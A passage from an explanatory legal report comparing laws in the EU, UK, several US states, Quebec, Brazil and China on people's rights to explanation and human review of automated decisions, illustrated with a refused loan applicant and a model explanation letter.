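Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

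These duties make a good review more likely, but they don't give any individual a right to one. A lender could comply by having trained staff monitor the system's results and step in when something looks wrong. The applicant with the false missed payment would have no right to require them to review the application. If the lender neglects its duties, the applicant can complain to the authority that supervises it, but that is slower and less certain than having the application reviewed again.

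Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. If someone faces a significant decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, and considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain, on request, the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer does not have to reconsider the outcome. Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so the applicant in version B could use it even if the loan officer had read the whole file. An applicant who learns that a missed payment explains the score can then ask for the record to be corrected under the GDPR.

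These rules don't yet help loan applicants. According to Rijo's explainer, amendments published on 24 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems covered by product safety law, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it is probably delayed in practice too.

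### Platform workers and users of online platforms

Two other EU laws come closer to a true right of review, each for a particular group.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, whether they are employees or self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, a safeguard the Dutch authority found missing at Uber. Workers can also ask the platform to explain and review any decision that an automated system made *or supported*. For more serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay for work done, the platform must give written reasons. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

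The words "or supported" make this the strongest of the European rights. A platform cannot avoid a review by showing that an employee looked at the case first, so the worker does not have to prove what that employee did or didn't do. A driver in version B's position would be entitled to a review where the loan applicant might not be. However, a directive works through national legislation, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass. A driver whose country is late may have trouble enforcing these rights against a private company in the meantime.

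Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets people and businesses that use online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, complain when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or stops content from earning money. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform may fully automate the original decision, but appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Small companies are generally exempt. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 20 does not require the decision to have a significant effect, so a user can complain about the removal of a single photo.

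### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare in which the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision-maker. Under a test close to the British and European ones, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

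Californians' main right is to opt out, which bars the business from using the technology for their decision. A business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the outcome, so the business often chooses which of the two people get. The opt-out has the advantage of working before the applicant is harmed, but an appeal is more useful to someone who saw no reason to worry until they were refused.

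Some people may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. An employer need not offer either for a hiring tool that it uses only to assess whether candidates can do the job, as long as the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The underlying statute also exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules do not apply to most ordinary consumer loans. Under federal law, a refused borrower is entitled to the main reasons for the refusal and can dispute a mistake in a credit report, but has no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

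Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have let people appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower act, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new act covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. "Materially influences" appears to cover version B, where an officer refused because of the score. "Commercially reasonable" gives businesses some room to refuse a review, though how much is still untested.

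### Quebec, Brazil and China

Quebec's rule has applied to private businesses since September 2023, and public bodies have a similar one. It covers any decision, however minor, based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The business must tell the person that it made the decision this way and, on request, give the reasons and main factors behind it. The person must also be able to submit observations to a member of staff who is in a position to review the decision. This guarantees access to someone who can change the outcome, but the wording does not explicitly require that person to reconsider it.

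Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to request review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including those that build a credit or consumer profile. The version passed in 2018 required a natural person to carry out the review, but the government removed this requirement by decree before the law took effect. Congress put a similar requirement back in 2019, and the president vetoed it, partly on the ground that it would burden start-ups. People can therefore request a review, but the law doesn't guarantee that a human will do it, and a second program could review the decision using the same data.

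Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and can refuse to let the organisation decide by automated means alone. As in the right-to-object reading of the GDPR, the organisation may automate until someone refuses. The law does not specify what happens after a refusal, though presumably a human then has to take part in a new decision.

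### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Right | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated significant decision | No such decision outside three exceptions; human intervention on request under two of them | Controller, before automating and again on request |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated significant decision | Information, representations, human intervention, contest | Controller gives information; person asks for the rest |
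| EU AI Act, Article 86 (probably from December 2027) | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | Explanation only | Person asks deployer |
| Platform Work Directive (through national law) | Decision that a system took or supported | Explanation and review; a human must decide on suspensions | Platform for suspensions; worker asks for the rest |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platform's decision on content or an account | Complaint that staff supervise | User complains to platform |
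| California (from January 2027) | Significant decision without human involvement | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Person opts out or appeals |
| Colorado (due January 2027) | Adverse outcome that technology materially influenced | Human review where commercially reasonable | Person asks business |
| Quebec | Any exclusively automated decision | Reasons, and observations to staff able to review | Business gives notice; person asks for the rest |
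| Brazil | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | Review, not necessarily by a human | Person asks controller |
| China | Automated decision with a major influence on a person | Explanation, and refusal of automation alone | Person asks or refuses |

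## What can someone do when a human already took part?

In version B, the officer spends five minutes on the application but never opens the bank statement. That review may well be enough to satisfy the ICO's draft. If so, the applicant has no right to human intervention, even though the refusal came from a score of 540 and a false entry.

Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) describes the same gap in government. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, is testing an AI model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review. The DWP says staff will make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

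The applicant has other routes, and most of them apply however much a human did. Few of them lead to a new decision, though.

### Seeing and correcting the data

The applicant can ask the lender for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The ICO generally treats a system's output about an identifiable person as personal data, so the reply should include the score of 540 as well as the credit record. The reply should also include anything the officer wrote about the application. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that people generally can't obtain thoughts that nobody wrote down. The lender must also explain the system's logic if the decision was solely automated and significant, but the applicant in version B may get the score without that explanation.

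Once the applicant knows about the missed payment, they can ask the lender to correct it, and the bank statement should settle it. Evidence matters because an organisation may refuse some repeated requests. The ICO's *Right to object* gives the example of someone who keeps asking for a correction after the organisation has investigated and found the data accurate, and who also makes unsubstantiated claims against it. If the false entry came from a credit reference agency, the applicant should ask the agency to correct it too, or the next lender will see the same mistake.

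The score itself is harder to correct. The right to correction covers only inaccurate data, and the ICO does not consider a prediction inaccurate if the organisation treats it as a prediction rather than a fact. Suppose a score of 540 means that 12 in 100 past borrowers with similar records failed to repay. An applicant with that score may be certain to repay, but the 12% figure would still be correct because it describes the past borrowers.

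It is simpler to correct the payment record and ask for a new score. One could also argue that 540 is inaccurate in another sense, because the lender's own formula gives 572 for the applicant's true history, and that seems reasonable to me.

The right to correction does not help people whose records are already accurate. The ICO warns that a system can predict badly for an "outlier", someone whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the data used to build it. For example, a diver who gets paid twice a year might have a poor score despite an accurate record.

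The lender has to correct the record, but that does not reopen the refusal either. The applicant must then apply again or persuade the lender to reconsider.

### The right to object

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to an organisation's use of their personal data, rather than to a decision itself. The organisation must then stop unless it can justify continuing. The UK's version, *Article 21 Right to object*, expressly covers profiling.

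According to the ICO, people have the right to object if the organisation's legal basis for using their data is a public task or legitimate interests. *The right to object to processing of personal data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives the same grounds under the EU's GDPR. People can also stop any use of their data for direct marketing, without giving a reason.

A lender can often say that it needs the data to decide on a contract the applicant asked for, and the applicant then has no right to object. The right also does not apply where the lender relies on consent, but the applicant can withdraw that consent. The lender should state its legal basis in its privacy notice. UK lenders can now automate decisions on the basis of legitimate interests, and if a lender switches to that basis, its customers gain a right to object.

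The applicant has to give reasons that relate to their own situation. A general dislike of credit scoring is unlikely to be enough. An applicant who can show that the scoring is causing them financial loss has a stronger case. The applicant can object in writing or by speaking to any member of staff, and doesn't have to mention Article 21. The organisation has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

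The organisation must then show "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or that it needs the data for legal claims. An organisation that relies on legitimate interests should already have weighed them against people's rights in general. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* says that repeating this exercise is not enough, because the organisation has to answer the particular reasons the person gave.

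Even a successful objection may not achieve much in version B. The lender would have to stop scoring the applicant, but Article 21 does not require it to withdraw a refusal. If the applicant objected to every use of their data, the lender could hardly lend to them. But an objection can cover a single purpose, so the applicant could object only to the scoring and ask the lender to assess their bank statements instead. This would work better before the decision than after it.

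Shoosmiths is more hopeful. The firm argues that an objection leads to a human review in practice, because someone has to judge whether the organisation's grounds are compelling. However, it accepts that this review may cover only the purposes and nature of the decision-making practice, not the individual decision. For example, a member of the lender's staff could think hard about whether the lender should be scoring applicants, but never look at the missed payment.

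The right to object is probably more useful against public bodies, which often rely on public task as their lawful basis for using personal data. A Universal Credit claimant could object to the DWP using their data to select claims for review, although the DWP would almost certainly reply that preventing fraud and error is a compelling reason to continue.

### Discrimination

Discrimination law applies to both human and automated decisions. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender, employer or public body can be liable for a practice that puts people of a particular sex, race or other protected characteristic at a disadvantage, unless it can show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

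This does not help our applicant, because a clerical error about a payment is unrelated to those characteristics. But a woman whom the system had marked down for a gap in her earnings during maternity leave might have a claim, even if the officer had spent an hour on her file.

Proving it is harder, because a single refusal doesn't show a pattern and the organisation holds the figures for everyone else. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a UK parliamentary report, adds that people often don't know an AI system is affecting them. The committee calls the law in this area "patchy and confused" and warns that some people will be unable to get redress.

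### Complaints and appeals

Benefit claimants have one of the better routes for challenging a decision. Someone who disagrees with a Universal Credit decision normally has a month to ask the DWP for a *mandatory reconsideration*, in which a member of staff looks at the decision again. If that fails, the claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal, which can hear evidence and replace the DWP's decision with its own. The claimant doesn't have to show that AI played any part, or even know whether it did. The appeal covers the benefit decision, but probably not the system's selection of that claim for review.

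The loan applicant can complain to the lender, which normally has eight weeks to give a final response. After that, the applicant can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and decides what is fair and reasonable. Its final decision binds the lender if the applicant accepts it. The complaint looks promising because the lender relied on a false entry while holding proof that it was false. The ombudsman could tell the lender to correct the record and pay compensation, and perhaps to reconsider the application. It would be unlikely to order the lender to make the £8,000 loan, since lenders may generally use their commercial judgement about whom to lend to.

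Rejected job applicants have no comparable appeal. An employer may agree to look again, but a candidate has few grounds other than discrimination for taking it to a tribunal. Losing the right to human intervention therefore matters a good deal in hiring, where the ICO found signs that managers were barely looking at low-scoring candidates.

### Arguing that the involvement was token

The applicant can also argue that the officer's involvement was only token, which would mean the lender owed them the safeguards. The lender must show that the involvement was more than token, as an Amsterdam court required of Uber, but the applicant needs some evidence to raise the argument.

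The timing of a decision can help show whether a person assessed the case. If the lender's log shows that the refusal came 20 seconds after the score appeared, and that nobody opened the credit record in between, it would be hard to call that an assessment. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers can find out when and why staff consulted their data, but not usually which employees did so. Like the SCHUFA ruling, it does not bind UK courts.

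The applicant can also check what the lender says about its process. Shoosmiths lists the controls that counted against a finding of solely automated processing in a recent Austrian case. The organisation trained its advisers to assess cases independently and had them routinely scrutinise the results. It also kept records, moderated decisions and offered an independent review. Advisers discussed the outcome with the person concerned, which is the only one of these controls that an applicant can check from memory, by recalling whether anyone at the lender spoke to them.

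An organisation's own documents can also show that it knew its human review might be weak. The DWP has a tool that suggests a medical profile for claims to Employment and Support Allowance, a sickness benefit. The department says that a member of staff reviews each case before deciding, but its own risk assessment acknowledged that staff might simply accept the suggestion, which would make their part less meaningful, according to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*. A claimant could reasonably ask what the department did about this known risk, although the assessment does not prove that anyone rubber-stamped a particular claim.

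The argument is strong against the officer who took 20 seconds and weaker against the one who took five minutes, because the log would show that the second officer opened the credit record. The applicant would then have to rely on the unread bank statement, a point that is stronger under the European guidelines than under the ICO's draft. An applicant who succeeded would get a review and possibly compensation for any damage, but the lender could still refuse the loan.

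### Public bodies and the duty to inquire

Public bodies have a further duty that private lenders do not. If the £8,000 were to come from a council scheme for home repairs, and the officer worked for the council, a court could consider whether the officer knew enough to make the decision lawfully.

The leading case, reported in 1977, was about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year started, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not established whether the council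 could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has to inquire into the system as well as the individual case. Our council officer would need to check the applicant's circumstances, which might include reading the bank statement. Someone at the council would also need to know whether the score suits this kind of loan and how reliable it is. The more heavily officers rely on the score, the more the council should find out about it. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises councils, warns that an authority may have trouble defending a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

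The main difficulty is that courts give public bodies a lot of room to decide how much to investigate. In *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), the High Court rejected a claim that ministers should have consulted more widely before allowing the reburial of Richard III in Leicester. It held that a court should step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable.

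Under that test, a council that tried its scoring system on a few hundred past cases would probably be safe, even if an expert would have used thousands. A council that bought the system on the basis of a sales brochure and never checked it would be much easier to challenge. The government may have a similar weakness. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concluded that the Home Office had not adequately assessed how two of its tools affected the quality of decisions, or how far they discriminated. The Open Rights Group is a campaign group, and no court has endorsed the opinion.

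The duty can still be demanding when the stakes are high. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a 2025 case about two men in immigration detention who had harmed themselves. The judge held that where there is evidence of severe mental illness, officials must look into the person's medical history and cannot rely on a "series of snapshots without context and background". An earlier ruling had said that a mere possibility of illness did not call for a full search of the records. These cases concerned health, not software, but they suggest that officials have more to look into when they know of warning signs, such as reports that a system often gets missed payments wrong.

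Lawyers disagree about whether courts should change the test they use to review these decisions. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that the usual deferential test is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because information about a system becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on that system. Courts may be readier to accept Huq's approach because it requires less of them, but the person affected would have a lot to prove.

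In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a Supreme Court justice, Lord Sales (2025) suggested that a duty like the one in Tameside could require public bodies to examine the risk of bias in systems they choose. He also thought courts should check whether the official had considered how accurately the system performs in live use and any important factors it leaves out. These views do not bind courts because he gave them in a lecture rather than a judgment.

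In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. Public bodies have a statutory duty to consider equality, and the court held that having an officer check each match was not enough to meet it. The ruling is perhaps the best precedent for someone told by a public body that "a human made the decision", although it is limited to discrimination.

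Bringing a case is hard. A claimant must apply promptly, and within three months at the latest. Courts do not usually order disclosure of documents in these cases. Sales suggested that judges should be more willing to extend the deadline where a system is opaque, and that public bodies should have to explain how the system works before the claim begins. Courts also expect people to use any suitable appeal first, so a benefit claimant would normally have to go to the tribunal. If the council's applicant won, the court would most likely cancel the refusal and tell the council to decide again. The council could then read the bank statement, check the score properly and still refuse the loan because the applicant's rent is too high.

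## How should an organisation explain the human judgement?

Most ways of challenging a loan decision are hard to use if the applicant doesn't know how it was made. The applicant can't dispute a missed payment that the lender never mentioned, or argue that an officer's involvement was token without some idea of what the officer did.

The most detailed British advice on what to tell people is *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance describes good practice and is not a statutory code. It is under review because of the 2025 Act, according to the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake*.

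In their guidance, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute advise organisations to explain decisions that a person made with a system's help as well as fully automated ones. The GDPR's specific duties to explain a system's logic apply only to solely automated decisions, so they infer the wider duty from its general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability, which apply to any use of personal data. Where a person was meaningfully involved, the organisation should tell the applicant how and why that person reached their judgement. The European Parliament wanted a similar duty in the GDPR but did not get it. An applicant in version B may struggle to enforce a duty that rests on such broad principles, although Article 86 of the AI Act should eventually give EU applicants a firmer basis.

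### Process, outcome and the two explanations that matter most

A *process-based* explanation describes how the organisation designed and runs its system, while an *outcome-based* explanation gives the reasons for one person's result. The lender might publish a page about testing its scoring system every quarter and training its officers to question the scores. The applicant could read that page and still not know why the lender refused the loan. They need to hear that a missed payment took 32 points off their score and that the officer saw no reason to make an exception.

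The guidance lists six types of explanation, and the ICO expects organisations to prioritise two of them in most cases. A *rationale* explanation gives the reasons for the decision in plain language, so that people can challenge reasons they think are wrong or work out what to change before applying again. A *responsibility* explanation tells people who was involved and whom to contact for a human review. It should also cover how long the review will take, what the reviewer will consider and how the reviewer will explain the result. The other four types deal with the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the decision's effects.

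The organisation can name a role or team as the contact instead of an individual. The guidance suggests that the review should involve someone who made the original decision. That person can explain the decision best, but may also be the least inclined to change it.

The ICO's *Task 6*, a chapter on presenting explanations, recommends putting the most relevant information first and linking to the rest, so that people don't have to read all six explanations at once. It also recommends treating the explanation as a conversation, in which people can discuss the decision with a competent human. Some lenders can explain the calculation before anyone applies. An applicant who saw then that a missed payment was lowering their score could correct the record and avoid being refused for that reason.

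### From a score to reasons about one person

A score describes how people with similar records have behaved, but the officer has to decide about one applicant. The ICO's *Task 4* sets out how to get from the score to that decision.

The officer starts with the inputs that affected the score most. In the loan case, the missed payment lowered it from 572 to 540. The officer then checks whether the pattern behind that drop makes sense for this applicant. Past borrowers who missed payments may have defaulted more often, but that correlation does not show that missing a payment makes people default, let alone that this applicant will. Finally, the officer combines the factors that seem relevant with what they know about the applicant, reaches a conclusion, and explains it in words the applicant can follow.

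The ICO's example for the middle step is a job candidate who spent several years caring full-time for family. A model rejects the candidate based on a strong correlation between long periods of unemployment and poor performance at work. The recruiter has to consider whether that correlation should count for much here, since caring for relatives is quite different from failing to find a job. In another example, the check supports the model's prediction, which is a high risk of lung cancer based partly on family history. The doctor knows the patient doesn't smoke, considers the genes and environment that families share, and concludes that family history is important in this case.

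Software can't do this step, so the ICO's *Task 5* recommends training staff to apply results to the individual case rather than uniformly. It points out that people probably expect not to be treated as a demographic probability when a decision is made about them. "Applicants with records like yours default more often" may explain the score, but not why the officer thought the score was right about this applicant.

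Asking staff to pick out the factors that seem reasonable can be risky. Suppose the model lowered the applicant's score mainly because of their address, but the officer wrote about the missed payment because it sounded like a better reason. The letter might describe the officer's thinking accurately and still mislead the applicant about the score. It is safer to state first what drove the score and then, separately, what the officer made of it.

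### What to say about the human part

The guidance has no standard form for describing what the human did, but most of what an applicant needs follows from it fairly directly.

The account should begin with the system's output, in this case a score of 540 against a cut-off of 580, because "an automated assessment" is too vague. It should also state whether the officer saw the score before or after reading the file. An officer who had already read the file could compare the score with their own view, but seeing the score first may have influenced how they read everything else.

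The applicant also needs to know what else the officer considered and which relevant documents the officer did not read. Lenders will probably like this item least, since it can expose a poor review. But without it, the applicant cannot tell whether sending the bank statement would give the officer any new information.

The weight the officer gave the score is harder to describe. Few officers could accurately say that it counted for 60% of their decision. They can more usefully say whether the score was decisive, or whether they would have refused the loan even with a score of 590. The officer should then explain why they agreed with the score or departed from it. The applicant also needs to know who can change the result, as this may not be the person they first speak to.

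### Information about the decision itself

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 is stricter, but it deals with significant decisions that are solely automated. An organisation that makes such a decision must give the person information about that particular decision, and the ICO says repeating the privacy notice is not enough. For example, a lender's privacy notice might tell every customer that the lender uses credit records to assess risk, but a refused borrower might need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it found.

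The organisation should also tell people whether it used profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. When it announces the decision, it must explain how people can use the other safeguards. The ICO recommends systems that keep an audit trail of the key points in the decision. It also expects organisations to understand why a system produced its result instead of any alternatives it evaluated.

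These requirements do not apply if an officer was meaningfully involved, so an applicant whose file was read properly may have a weaker claim to an explanation than one whose file nobody read. A lender could avoid this disparity by sending everyone the same kind of letter, which would also be prudent because it cannot always be sure that an officer's involvement was meaningful.

### The phone contract in Vienna

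The EU's leading ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not be relied on to pay. But Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

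CK complained, and in October 2019 an Austrian court held that the company had not explained enough. She asked Vienna's city council to enforce the decision, but it refused because it considered that the company had already done what the law required, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She took the council to court, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same method over twelve months, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

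The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The company also could not refuse to explain because the calculation was too complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan case, the lender could explain that the applicant would have scored 572 without the missed payment.

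The word "actually" matters because the explanation CK received did not fit what had happened to her. If the operator had relied on a different profile from the one she was shown, the company had to explain why the two results differed. Her case was unusual because the contradiction was obvious. Most inaccurate explanations probably fit the outcome, which makes them much harder to detect.

Like SCHUFA, the company had relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company which considers some of the information secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people. Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

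In their British guidance, the ICO and the Turing doubt that the explanations they recommend will normally reveal trade secrets, and they tell organisations to justify and document any detail they leave out. They accept that fraud investigators may need to say less, because people could use the reasons to avoid detection. Telling the loan applicant about the 32 points reveals a little of the lender's formula, but a rival would need a great many letters like this to reconstruct it. An officer's reasons for refusing one person are even less likely to be a trade secret.

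The ruling concerns automated decisions and does not require anyone to explain an officer's thinking. But its standard is a good one for explaining that thinking, since an applicant in version B also needs to know what the lender actually did.

### Two letters

After the five-minute review in which the officer never opened the bank statement, the lender might write:

> Dear applicant,
>
> Thank you for applying for a loan. Our team reviewed your application carefully, using a range of information. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a loan at this time. If you have any questions, please contact customer services.

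Nothing in this letter is clearly false, except perhaps the word "carefully". The applicant can ask for a copy of their data or make a general complaint, but they could have done either without the letter. They do not know that a system scored them, so they have no reason to ask whether the decision was automated. They also cannot correct the record, because they do not know it is wrong.

An adequate letter about the same decision would be longer:

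> Dear applicant,
>
> We have refused your application for a loan of £8,000. A loan officer made this decision on 4 June, using a score from our automated system. You scored 540, and we normally lend to people who score at least 580. The main reason for your low score was a payment in March that your credit record shows as missed. Without that entry, you would have scored 572. The officer saw the score first and then read your credit record, but did not read the bank statement in your file. The officer based the decision on the score and the missed payment. Our officers can approve loans for people who score below 580, but this officer decided not to because the missed payment was recent. If any of this is wrong, or you would like us to consider something else, you can write to our lending review team at the address above. An officer who has not worked on your application will look at it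 again, along with anything you send. That officer can change the decision and will write to you with reasons within a month.

The applicant can now point to the bank statement and ask the lender to correct the record. They also know that the correction will leave them eight points short, so they have good reason to send evidence that they can afford the repayments and ask the new officer to use the discretion to lend below 580. If the lender refuses to look again, the applicant can use its admission that the statement went unread to argue that the first officer's involvement was not meaningful.

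The letter explains the decision well, but the decision was poor. The applicant also gets no warning that their high rent could count against them, because the officer never considered it. A reviewer may correct the mistake and refuse the loan because of the rent instead.

An officer who had to admit in a letter that they had not read a bank statement would probably read it first. Many lenders would hesitate to send such an admission, but it might no longer be needed once the officer had read the statement.

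### When people want an explanation

The ICO helped commission two citizens' juries on explanations in February 2019, while preparing the guidance with the Turing. The 36 jurors, 18 in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, roughly reflected England's population. They spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes the systems as 75% accurate with a full explanation, 85% accurate with a partial one, and 95% accurate with none.

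The votes depended heavily on the subject, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report:

| Use of AI | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job candidates | 7 | 20 | 9 |
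| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors mostly wanted the right answer quickly. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you have won. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision, learn from it or check it for bias. On recruitment, however, Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one.

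The juries did not consider loans. A refused borrower is probably more like a rejected job candidate than a stroke patient, because the data may be wrong and the borrower may be able to address the reasons for the refusal.

The survey experiments in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* likewise found that people value systems they can understand but put accuracy first when they have to choose. Both studies presented accuracy and explanation as competing goals, though, and some experts reject that trade-off because it is often possible to explain an accurate system. The trade-off hardly arises for the human part of a decision, because an officer who writes down what they read does not make the score less accurate. Writing it down does take the officer time, which several jurors accepted as a reason for explaining less.

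Most jurors thought an AI system's explanation should be similar to a human's in situations where a human would normally explain the decision. When the ICO and the Turing put the juries' findings to people from industry, some agreed, but others wanted a higher standard for AI. They argued that people tend to explain their decisions in ways that make themselves look good and do not accurately describe how they decided. If so, the officer's account may be less reliable than the lender's account of the score.

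### Do people know why they decided?

An officer can give a false reason without lying. The officer may see a score of 540, decide to refuse the application, and then search the credit record for a reason to write down. The officer may find a missed payment and, by the end of the note, believe that it was the reason for the refusal.

People can make up reasons for a choice without realising it. The Institute of Art and Ideas essay *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* describes experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University. The researchers showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they preferred. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other one. Most people did not notice the swap, and they explained the choice they had not made as confidently as their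 real choices.

Stated reasons may still have value. Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, and people may have no definite reason for their preference. Some participants may also have noticed the switch and been too polite to mention it. An older experiment, reported by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, is open to similar doubts. Shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread this experiment as evidence that people cannot reliably observe their own decision-making.

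More recent work is encouraging. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) tested whether people could describe how they had weighed options with several features, which is closer to what a loan officer does. Participants were often highly accurate, more so than informed outsiders and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. But accuracy varied considerably from person to person, and the researchers found surprisingly little earlier work that directly tested people's ability to describe their own choices in this way.

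None of these experiments involved reviewers working with an AI system's score. Reviewers have a stronger motive than laboratory participants to give a respectable reason, because saying "I followed the score" could get them and their employer into trouble. On this evidence, a reviewer's account is useful but needs checking against another source.

One check is to apply the CJEU's suggestion to the officer and ask how far different facts would have changed the result. Suppose the officer has handled 50 applications that each showed one recent missed payment. The officer approved 23 of the 25 with scores above 580, but only one of the 25 with scores below 580. The missed payment cannot explain the difference, because all 50 applicants had one. The officer was probably following the score, or something else in the files correlated with it. This wouldn't prove what happened in any one case,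 but it would be a good reason to doubt a note that mentions only the missed payment.

### What a record can prove

Suppose the lender's log for the five-minute refusal shows that the score appeared at 10.02 and the officer opened the credit record at 10.03. At 10.06 the officer wrote "recent missed payment, no reason to go below cut-off", and at 10.07 refused the loan. The applicant complains three weeks later. If nobody can edit the log, the lender can use it to prove that the officer recorded the reason before refusing the loan, not after the complaint. The log also shows that the officer never opened the bank statement.

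The log cannot show whether the officer read the credit record or just had it open on the screen while taking a phone call. It also cannot show whether the officer decided at 10.02 or at 10.06. A note can be a rationalisation even if the officer wrote it before the decision took effect. If the same sentence appears in 300 other files, it is weak evidence that the officer thought about this case.

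A lender could learn more about the score's influence by having officers record a provisional view before the system shows them the score. If an officer wrote "approve" at 10.01, saw a score of 540 at 10.02 and refused the loan at 10.07 without reading anything else, the score almost certainly changed the officer's mind, even if the note gives another reason. If the provisional view was already "refuse", the score probably made less difference. Recording a provisional view takes extra time, and it is informative only if the officer has read the file first.

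The applicant can still use a reason that the officer made up afterwards. If the lender says it refused the loan because of a missed payment, the bank statement undermines the refusal even if that was not the officer's real reason. The lender must then reconsider or find another reason. If it quickly gives a new one that is not in the original record, the applicant has good grounds to suspect that the first was not the real reason either.

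## How does someone request a human review, and how long does it take?

In version A, nobody at the lender has looked at the application, so there is no officer's note to dispute. The applicant can ask for a person to review it, and under both UK and EU law the lender normally has a month to respond.

### Finding the way in

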